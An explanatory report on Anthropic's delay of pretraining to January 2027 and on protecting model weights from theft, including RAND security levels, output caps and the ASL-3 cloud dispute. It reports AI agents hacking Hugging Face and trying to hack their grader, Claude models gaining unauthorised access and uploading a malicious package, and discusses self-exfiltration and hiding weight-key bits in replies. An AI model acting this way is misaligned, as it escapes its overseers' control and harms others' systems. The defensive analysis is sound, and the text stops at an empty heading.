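# Weight theft protection and behavioural control as Anthropic's reasons for delaying pretraining to January 2027

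## What Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026

Anthropic is a US artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude language models. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. His two main reasons were that Anthropic wanted better security around the model's weights and wanted the model to be better aligned. If progress by January does not satisfy the company, it will wait longer.

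Anthropic announced the delay in a short passage of Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay of more than 4,000 words that also proposes legislation for the most advanced AI. The company postponed the start of training, though some reporters wrote that it had postponed the release of a model.

### What the terms mean

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine its output for any text it receives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes them as settings that a model learns during training and that make up its digital "brain". Unlike a brain, the weights are also a file, and anyone who copies it can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement.

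Training produces the weights in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the model predicts what comes next in a very large body of data, and the training program adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Most of a model's general knowledge comes from this stage. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and what tasks it can do. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Throughout training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that they don't lose the whole run to a hardware fault. Weights can therefore be stolen long before the model is finished.

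Alignment is how far a model's own dispositions match what its developers intend. Press definitions are looser. Nolan includes how well a model follows its user's instructions, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report, refers to human values and intent in general. Users and developers can disagree, for example when a customer asks for malware and Anthropic wants the model to refuse. Behavioural control is a wider term that covers alignment as well as the monitoring and access limits a developer places around a model.

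### The September essay

The delay follows an argument Amodei made eleven weeks earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, proposed that AI companies slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, so that work on the risks could keep up. Two developments had prompted the proposal. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the grader that was scoring them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet.

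The plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies with access close to an employee's, coordination among democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as that proves possible. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that by late November the company had brought in the evaluation groups METR and SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

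Amodei's September essay said that pacing means taking enough time to align and safeguard models, and having outsiders confirm that companies have done so. It does not mean halting training. The essay also addressed an old objection to slowing down, that nobody could say what the extra time was for. Amodei thought this was a good objection in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of stronger models. They can learn more from today's models. On this view, the value of a delay depends mostly on the work done during it.

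In the November essay, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for going slowly enough to steer. Delaying one training run is compatible with that position. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that a few hours later the heads of OpenAI wrote that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model.

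### The wording and its qualifications

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the web forum LessWrong, reproduces the key paragraph of the announcement. Anthropic had decided that training its next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". It therefore delayed pretraining, "primarily" to protect the model's weights better and raise "the quality of its alignment".

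The word "primarily" leaves room for other reasons, but the paragraph names none. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) uses "mainly" instead. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (Slashdot, 2026), an extract from a TechCrunch report, has no such qualifier, and neither does *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), so the two reasons look like a complete list.

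The dates are also imprecise. A six-week delay ending on 1 January would have begun on 20 November, so unless the run is to start well into January, part of the delay had already passed when Amodei announced it.

Amodei denied that any safety or security incident, or any credible concern that one had occurred, had prompted the decision. His denial covers only the cause of the delay. In September he had acknowledged that incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe, had happened at Anthropic too, and Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, recalls that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software. Nolan reports that over the weekend before the announcement, a rumour circulated in the industry that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. According to Gangwar, Anthropic has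 since published a paper on the subject and said that it has no real-world consequences. Neither reporter offers evidence linking this work to the delay.

Research at smaller scale continues. In a footnote that Slashdot quotes, Amodei expects this to recover "some (but far from all) of the delay". Developers commonly test changes to data and methods on small models before using them in a large run, so a run that begins in January can use better data and methods than one that began in November. The run starts at least six weeks late, but the resulting delay in capabilities is somewhat shorter.

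Amodei did not name the model or give a launch date. Rojas notes that customers can keep using the current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released on 9 November.

It is less clear how far any of this binds Anthropic in future. Amodei describes the company's voluntary actions as "first steps" towards following the proposed legal framework, and hopes to formalise them over time. In the accounts by Slashdot and Lotz, "experiment" or "experimental" describes only one measure, a 14-day wait before Anthropic puts new models to work on capabilities research. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, is therefore probably too broad in writing that Amodei calls all of the actions experiments rather than permanent commitments. The pretraining delay looks more like a decision about one run. The higher standard behind it applies to "the next generation of models",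 which could cover several, but Amodei's paragraph contains no promise to delay a later run if the safeguards lag again.

### Three measures announced with the delay

The same essay describes three other restraints, which apply at different points in a model's life.

Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The pause will last until the company improves its misuse classifiers, which detect and block harmful requests from users, whether or not pretraining of the next model has begun. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei explains that Anthropic had found these classifiers below the standard that more capable models require, and that the pause has delayed some launches.

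Anthropic also held back the full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use by the company's own staff and systems while Anthropic continued testing the model and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Amodei describes this in the past tense, so the limits may already have ended.

After training a model that "advances the frontier", in the phrase Lotz quotes, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Parekh notes that safety and security work can use the model during that time. The wait targets recursive self-improvement, which Amodei treats as a matter of degree. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he describes the range. At the mild end, a model writes code to filter data, which AI companies have relied on for years. At the far end, a model builds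 its successor, which builds another, and no human intervenes or understands what is going on. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days and concedes that 14 is much shorter. The defence, according to Slashdot, is that even a limited wait gives researchers more time to study a new model before it contributes to the next one. Anthropic's own wait could also grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

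Most of the inaccurate reports confuse these measures. Johnson writes that Anthropic is pausing the release of its latest model and limiting employees' use of it, and that the delay gives researchers six more weeks to build protections. Amodei's words, quoted in the same article, do not support this. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, and employees cannot be making limited use of a model whose training has not started. Nolan also opens with Anthropic "pumping the brakes on the release of its next AI model", but correctly reports in the next sentence that the company pushed back training. Deutscher says Anthropic is pausing the model's development, which is too broad because development includes the smaller-scale research that continues.

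The ABC News headline correctly refers to training. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report (Eadicicco, 2026), leads with the paused general release. Both are accurate, but they describe different measures, and anyone who saw only the headlines could easily take them for conflicting accounts of one decision.

The mistake matters because a postponed release would mean Anthropic had a finished model and was keeping it from customers. Staff could be using its weights, and a thief could copy them. Because Anthropic has postponed pretraining instead, the next model has no trained weights yet. Its release will probably come later as a result, but without a launch date nobody outside the company can say how much later.

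### Alignment or guardrails

Reports also differ over what Anthropic wants to improve besides security. Amodei refers to "the quality of its alignment". Deutscher paraphrases the delay as giving engineers time to develop better safety guardrails, and Johnson refers to new protections that strengthen the model's safeguards. Such paraphrases replace a claim about the model's own dispositions with one about mechanisms for controlling its behaviour.

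Amodei's own wording also varies. He sets a standard of "alignment and security" for starting the run, but in the sentence Johnson quotes, he says the delay will grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Safety is broader than alignment, so under a literal reading of the second statement, Anthropic could start the run because monitoring had improved, even if alignment had not improved much.

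The planned work suggests that Amodei means alignment in the narrow sense, among other things. According to Slashdot, the work includes cleaning pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks and graders that a model meets in post-training. If a grader can be fooled, a model that cheats gets a high score, and training then makes cheating more likely. Repairing the grader changes what the model learns to do, which a filter around the finished model cannot do. Anthropic is also moving staff to monitoring and safeguards, which belong to behavioural control more broadly. "Alignment" accurately describes the stated reason, but that reason leaves out the part of the effort that "guardrails" describes.

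The choice between the words "guardrail" and "alignment" affects what Anthropic could show in January. Engineers can test a guardrail on existing models by building the filter, attacking it and counting what gets through. Nobody can measure the alignment of a model that does not exist yet, so before the run Anthropic could at most offer evidence that its cleaned data and repaired environments make smaller models behave better, and an argument that the result will carry over to a larger one.

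It also affects what happens when a protection fails. A monitor can stop a badly aligned model from doing harm while the monitor works, but it doesn't change the model's dispositions. Filters and monitors usually run on the developer's computers, outside the weights, so someone who stole the weights would get the model without them. The stolen copy would keep any alignment Anthropic had trained into the model, at least until the thief trained it out.

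## What it means to steal a model's weights, and how theft is prevented

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters, monitors or usage limits. The thief can also train it further, for example to stop it refusing harmful requests or to make it better at hacking. The developer can end a customer's access by closing their account, but can't revoke a stolen copy of the weights.

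Most later work on the subject builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND. According to RAND, one or possibly two leading models had already leaked and could not be recovered: a Meta model in 2023 and, less clearly, a Mistral model in early 2024. In both cases, the developer had given copies to outsiders and someone posted one online, without any break-in.

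Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training, the most expensive part of building a model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two models that are now old. The thief still has to pay to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs to know the architecture, the structure the weights fit into, though a skilled engineer might infer it from the stolen file.

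The harm a thief can do with stolen weights depends largely on their hardware. Loading a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), at two bytes each, takes 2 terabytes of memory, or about a dozen large AI chips, which a criminal group could rent. Running hundreds of thousands of copies, to do AI research or attack many targets at once, takes data centres that few organisations other than states and large companies have.

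### Threats that resemble weight theft

Distillation means training a new model to imitate another by using the other model's outputs. It requires only the ability to ask the original model questions. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) notes that such imitations usually perform significantly worse than the original. Weight security does little against distillation, because the developer sends the outputs out deliberately. Limiting how many queries one account can make helps somewhat, and is one of the measures RAND recommends.

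Stealing research methods does not give the thief a model to run immediately. But Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a stolen training technique can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. A technique can therefore be worth more than any single model. It is also harder to protect, because someone can reveal a good idea in a short conversation. Weight security helps a little, because a model's weights can reveal some of the methods used to build it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat weight security as a base to which a company must add further measures.

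Someone who misuses a model through an account does not obtain its weights. A user with a stolen password is still subject to the developer's filters and monitoring, and the developer can cut off access. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach of this kind at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used the model Mythos Preview through access that the company had given a contractor. No theft of weights was reported. Vetting contractors and controlling logins would make both account misuse and weight theft harder, but guarding the weight file would not have stopped this breach.

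A model could also copy out its own weights, which researchers call self-exfiltration. The result resembles theft, but the attacker is already inside and may have permission to run code there. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) classify this as an insider threat. They expect defences against hostile states to cover much of it, though their draft contains no measures specific to it. Weight security should reduce this risk more than it reduces distillation or account misuse, because a barrier to outgoing data works no matter who is sending it.

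### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time, money and existing access they have for one operation. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the protection a developer needs against the attacker class with the same number. The resources in the table come from the full definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce.

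| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime group or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Fewer people with access, restricted software interfaces, two independent layers of security |
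| SL4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million, state infrastructure | Hardware limits on output, encryption during use, four layers |
| SL5 | Top state agency, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, access built up over decades | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

The step from SL3 to SL4 matters in practice because the strongest states can each run more than 100 of the operations that SL4 should stop every year. SL5 concerns attacks on the few targets that such a state wants most. RAND's wording is also more cautious for SL5. It says a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most attacks of its class, but that one could only "plausibly" claim the same for SL5.

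RAND lists 38 routes, in nine categories, that could get an attacker closer to the weights. They include unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate, tapping cables, reading the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off, and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them somewhere. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device. Eight are probably feasible for states but not for criminals, so a company that has only defended itself against criminals may have no defence against those eight.

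Many of these routes are alternatives, so strong protection against one does not make up for weak protection against another. For example, excellent software security is of little use if a forgotten copy of the weights sits on a less secure server.

The levels are expert judgements, and the experts agreed much more about the lower ones. On SL4 and SL5, opinions ranged from the view that SL3 measures would be enough against anybody to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND offers its lists of measures as a rough calibration rather than a compliance standard, so a company's claim to have reached SL4 would mean less than a pass in a standardised crash test.

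RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It would require new hardware and probably help from national security agencies, and some of the work could take years. Thiergart and colleagues, whose task force includes security staff from AI companies, aim to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029. Their first draft covers only work that developers must start early because it can't be done at short notice, such as constructing buildings, ordering hardware and setting up staff vetting.

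### The main defences

The simplest improvement is to keep fewer copies of the weights and fewer ways of reaching them. RAND recommends keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems and giving staff access only through a narrow software interface. A researcher can send the model a prompt or start a training job but cannot read the file. Most work does not need the whole file. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or impractical. Thiergart and colleagues also restrict programs, allowing only tested and cryptographically signed code to run next to the weights and banning interactive coding there.

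Two-person approval prevents anyone from carrying out a sensitive operation, such as exporting weights, alone. Engineers can enforce the rule by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither half works without the other. An attacker who has bribed one employee or stolen one login then needs a second employee or login. Thiergart and colleagues consider two-person approval particularly important for private companies, which cannot vet their staff as thoroughly as an intelligence agency can.

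They propose vetting in five tiers, from basic checks to verified interviews with employees and their referees. Monitoring becomes more intensive as access increases, and some restrictions continue after a person leaves. They leave open whether any private vetting programme could withstand a determined state.

Isolation keeps the weights away from networks that an attacker can reach. In the proposed SL5 design, training and all other work that uses the weights takes place in "weight enclaves", clusters of computers that each sit within a single facility. A wider research network surrounds them, and it too has no connection to the internet. AI models that run their own research experiments do so in confined environments on this outer network, away from the weights. The design may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, because enclaves are not allowed to connect to each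 other directly.

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to compute with them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights within a protected part of the hardware, so an attacker who controls the rest of the server still can't read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed on its value, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for production use. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on the server's main processor for part of the protection, and commercial products were not designed to protect against physical attacks.

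### Limiting how much data can leave

Weights are far larger than most valuable secrets, which helps the defender because they take longer to copy. The trillion-parameter model above takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 44 hours over a connection of 100 megabits a second, and about 185 days at 1 megabit a second.

A cap on outgoing data slows theft even when nobody has noticed the attacker. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) states that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes of information, whatever the method of attack. A cap of 1 megabit a second lets out about 10.8 gigabytes a day. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that an attacker who takes over the software cannot raise it.

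The extra time also gives the defender more chances to notice the theft. Brown and colleagues model this by assuming a fixed probability, *p*, of detection each day. If the transfer takes *T* days, the probability that the thief finishes unnoticed is (1 − *p*)^*T*. With a 1 per cent chance of detection per day, a figure chosen here for illustration, a thief who needs 185 days has about a 16 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed.

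Compression weakens this protection considerably. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed version to work immediately. A thief can compress the weights much further, then repair the damage with more training after the theft. Brown and colleagues estimate that thieves could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 this way. The table applies those factors to the same example.

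| Stolen copy | Size | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time at 1 megabit a second | Chance of finishing unnoticed at 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 185 days | 16% |
| Compressed 16 times | 125 gigabytes | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days | 89% |
| Compressed 100 times | 20 gigabytes | 27 minutes | 1.9 days | 98% |

The evidence is better for the lower factor. Brown and colleagues compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model by a factor of about 16 and retrained it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01 per cent as much data as its pretraining used. Its accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by only 1.6 per cent. For higher factors, they rely partly on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals, which is a less direct measure than testing a recovered model. But larger models seemed to compress better, so a cautious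 developer would base its cap on the 20-gigabyte copy.

How low the cap can go depends on how much other data has to leave. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user of a text-only service receives ten pages of 500 words a day. At about six bytes a word, a million such users would receive 30 gigabytes a day, which requires 2.8 megabits a second. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the replies, since text compresses more easily than weights. It also suggests having the strongest model send only a few bits of guidance to a weaker one, which writes the full answer. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and severely damaging. Both sides may be right about different systems, since a public chatbot has to send out much more data than a cluster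 that only trains models.

A cap on outgoing data must also limit the total across all routes. Ten separate connections, each running at 1 megabit a second, would cut the time needed to send the weights out from 185 days to under 19. A thief could also open many customer accounts and hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends identity checks and a rule that no message may leave the server unless it answers an incoming request. Another check is to recompute replies and see whether the model would have produced them.

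*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a check of this kind on four models. The check quickly caught attackers who did not know the random seed, the starting number that determines how the model picks among likely words. Some attackers who knew the seed and hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token escaped detection for at least 250 replies. At 0.03 bits per token, this method is too slow to steal the weights directly, since even the 20-gigabyte copy would need more than 5 trillion tokens. But it could leak the key to an encrypted copy, because a 256-bit key would need only about 8,500 tokens.

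A network cap doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building, since 2 terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive. A strict cap can even create a new opportunity for theft. In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, transfers between enclaves that exceed the cap must travel on encrypted physical media, which then have to be guarded. This is one reason the plan includes physical security measures such as double-door entrances and a rule that two authorised people must always be present.

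A forensic watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's weights that can, after a theft, help the developer show where a copy came from. Brown and colleagues found that watermarks require few resources and are fairly robust. Watermarks do not help the developer recover a stolen model.

### How far the industry has come

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and lists weight security among their shared components. How well these companies actually protect their weights is harder to establish, because RAND acknowledges that they can't responsibly publish much of what they know about their own defences. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. If that is right, they can probably withstand criminal groups and many insiders, but not the standard operations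 of a capable state.

SL5 is further away. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says companies are unlikely, on the default path, to reach it before AI can automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues' main example of a company that needs SL5 is one approaching that stage, since a model that can do AI research would be worth a very large effort to steal. On these estimates, the models most worth stealing will probably arrive before the protection designed for them. In his paragraph on the delay, as StanislavKrym reproduces it, Amodei promises better protection for the next model's weights but does not name a security level.

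AI-assisted hacking makes the security levels less certain. RAND measured attackers by their people, time and money, and AI agents change how much skilled work a given sum can buy. If agents can find and exploit software flaws, one person with $10,000 may be able to attempt what took ten professionals several months in 2024. RAND's SL3 measures would then stop fewer attackers than they did when RAND listed them. RAND warned that its feasibility scores described conditions at the time and that some could change substantially.

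The clearest public evidence is the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face that Amodei cited in September. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI's systems had broken out of a testing environment to hack Hugging Face. According to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*, OpenAI said that its system had acted on its own. Breaking into a company's network is the first stage of a remote theft, and here AI did it without anyone directing it. To steal a frontier model, an attacker would still have to find, decrypt and send out the weights.

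AI can also help defenders, for example by reviewing code for flaws. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code or documents designed to mislead an AI reviewer, and that the best available detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated opponents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues raise the possibility that an attacker could poison training data so that a company's own model leaks secrets when given a particular trigger.

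These developments probably affect some defences much more than others. Software that keeps intruders out becomes less effective as flaws get easier to find. Bribing an employee or walking out with a drive still takes a person, at least for now. A hardware cap on outgoing data limits an expert AI hacker as much as a human one.

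## How Anthropic protects its weights now

Anthropic protects its weights under its own written standard, not RAND's scale. The standard comes from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks from its models. In 2025 the policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and since May of that year Anthropic has protected its most capable models at the third level, ASL-3. ASL-3 has one part on misuse and another on theft. The part on theft leaves out some attackers that RAND's SL3 covers, though the two levels have similar names.

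### Which attackers ASL-3 covers

In version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that attack many targets at once with known techniques. The standard did not cover state programmes that single out Anthropic, for example by recruiting an employee or combining software flaws in a new way. It also did not cover about ten non-state groups with similar resources.

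Anthropic left them out because it reasoned that a stolen model would not add much to the harm they could already do. This was plausible for the danger ASL-3 addressed, a model that helps someone with a basic science education make a chemical or biological weapon, since a capable state already employs experts. It is less convincing for a model that is very good at hacking or AI research, which a state might also find useful.

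The standard also covers fewer employees than the list suggests, because a footnote limits it to theft by "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process the weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have access or can request it and are therefore best placed to take the weights. RAND, by contrast, made reducing insider risk a key goal of SL3. Anthropic (2026) states on its policy page that before 14 May the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company widened the exclusion in the same month it activated the standard, and some critics suspected that it could not have met the earlier wording.

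Several of Anthropic's controls should still make theft harder for an employee with access. In October 2024 the company published a non-binding description of its planned controls, many of which were already in place. Nobody would keep permanent, high-level access to the weights. Employees who needed access would get it temporarily, after giving a reason, confirming their identity with a hardware device and getting a colleague's approval. Researchers would use tools that did not let them read the weights directly, and staff computers would run only approved software. Anthropic also planned to sweep its offices for surveillance equipment and to plant fake model weights that would set off an alarm if anyone opened them.

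Anthropic expected security and related work to occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. Version 2.2 called for independent checks of the company's threat analysis, an audit of a sample of the controls, and simulated attacks by well-known outside experts. The findings were to go to management. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided whether the company met the standard, then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. The ASL-3 requirements are public, but this arrangement leaves the public with little evidence of how well Anthropic meets them.

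### The dispute over cloud providers

Anthropic runs Claude partly in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI models. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that this arrangement broke Anthropic's written policy.

Anthropic had promised to protect its weights against corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams at the companies hosting its models. If a senior executive at one of those companies ordered a theft, the team could reach the servers, alter access records and read the weights out of memory. Preventing this would require precautions that ordinary data centres do not take, and Habryka noted that Anthropic itself had written about the need for many of them. Habryka complained that Anthropic's policy promised something the company was not doing,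 but did not think it was being especially reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied everywhere the company deployed its models, with no exceptions for cloud providers, but said he could not discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May 2025 amendment on insiders dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the amendment excluded this kind of theft from the standard. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft at AI's current level.

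These replies are compatible, because Anthropic could apply one standard everywhere even if that standard did not cover a cloud executive. But they depend on what "insider" means. Habryka and the people he had consulted took it to mean someone who works at Anthropic. The policy also had a separate provision for models running in a partner's environment, which suggests that a partner's staff did not count as Anthropic's own insiders. Habryka estimated that the company's reading would expand the group of sophisticated insiders from 50 to 100 people to 2,000 to 3,000.

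Karnofsky disputed those numbers, saying he associated sophisticated insiders with people authorised to access the weights. Habryka pointed out that the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which is broader. Karnofsky did not know why the footnote was worded that way.

Under the narrower reading, a data-centre executive is not a sophisticated insider, because such an executive normally has no authorisation to access Claude's weights. The standard therefore does cover the theft, which is awkward for Anthropic. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people too, though he said the judgement was not his to make.

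Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether someone who controls the building and the hardware could copy weights from a running server. Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial confidential computing products are weak against physical attacks, which is consistent with Habryka's concern. However, that finding is about the products in general, and Anthropic may have added protections that it does not disclose. Habryka guessed that there was about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Even a 6 per cent chance is not negligible, because nobody could undo the theft.

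Karnofsky said he would argue for clearer wording in the next version of the policy.

### What the 2026 policy promises

The next version, 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 and was a complete rewrite. Until then, Anthropic had committed to whatever safeguards would keep the risk from its own models acceptable, regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, explains the change by arguing that if one developer stops to build protections while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry and cannot commit to doing alone.

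| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan for security | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
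| Automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams | Ambitious security research projects, and full records of AI development that AI systems check for threats | Roughly SL4, plus protection against insiders with the highest level of access |

SL4, which should stop the standard operations of a leading state agency, is only a recommendation. Anthropic has made some further commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are also following the recommendations. Otherwise, its main commitment on theft is to keep security at ASL-3 or above, and it doesn't guarantee that this will stop attackers who keep adapting.

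The table in the policy does not define an insider, so it does not settle the dispute about cloud providers. One recommendation refers to "malicious employees and other insiders", which implies that an insider need not be an employee. This fits Anthropic's reading better than Habryka's, but the wording concerns models that can automate research, not the ASL-3 standard. Under the same part of the policy, companies bound by a credible safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. This implies that a cloud provider that builds its own models and is outside such a regime could still count as a threat.

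According to Anthropic's notes, versions 3.1 to 3.3 revised two capability thresholds, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over outside reviews and made clear that the company remained free to pause development. The notes list no change to weight security. Anthropic last updated the policy page on 2 December 2026, two days after Amodei announced the delay. The page still lists version 3.4 as current, so the update did not introduce a new version of the policy or stricter security rules for the postponed run.

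### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's practices have changed more than its written commitments. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which it published on 31 August, describes a company-wide security effort that began in early April and took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. The post followed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the incidents it had reported in July, and most of the security work came before them.

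Anthropic's security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that access controls had not been built for, and the company was adding infrastructure quickly. Mythos's appeal to such attackers makes the limits of ASL-3 more important, because the standard does not cover many of the best-resourced ones.

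About 150 product engineers moved to work on security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data, which leaves an attacker fewer accounts to take over. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so a thief who gets in must find or create an approved route out. This does not limit how much data can leave through approved routes, such as the one that carries replies to customers.

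Other changes make it harder for an intruder to move around unnoticed. Internal services must now verify each other's identity before they communicate. Anthropic has also retired old infrastructure and expanded its monitoring of individual machines, and it uses its own models to look for weaknesses in the isolated environments where it runs training and testing.

The post does not give before-and-after figures, such as how many accounts had standing access in March and in August. It does acknowledge that the spring effort missed model evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, and that Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. After months of strengthening its security, the company had still overlooked a route by which its models could reach the internet. That failure did not expose any weights, but it shows that a large security programme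 can miss a whole category of systems.

On 30 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also introduced restricted computing clusters for sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

The clusters may matter more for the delay. A separate cluster can have fewer users, programs and connections than the company's general systems. The benefit depends on details Anthropic has not made public, including whether "restricted" refers to people, software, network connections or all three. If the next model trains in such a cluster, its weights could have this protection from the first checkpoint. That would fit Amodei's stated reason for waiting, but it is an inference, since the report does not link the clusters to the postponed run.

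### What a count of fixes can show

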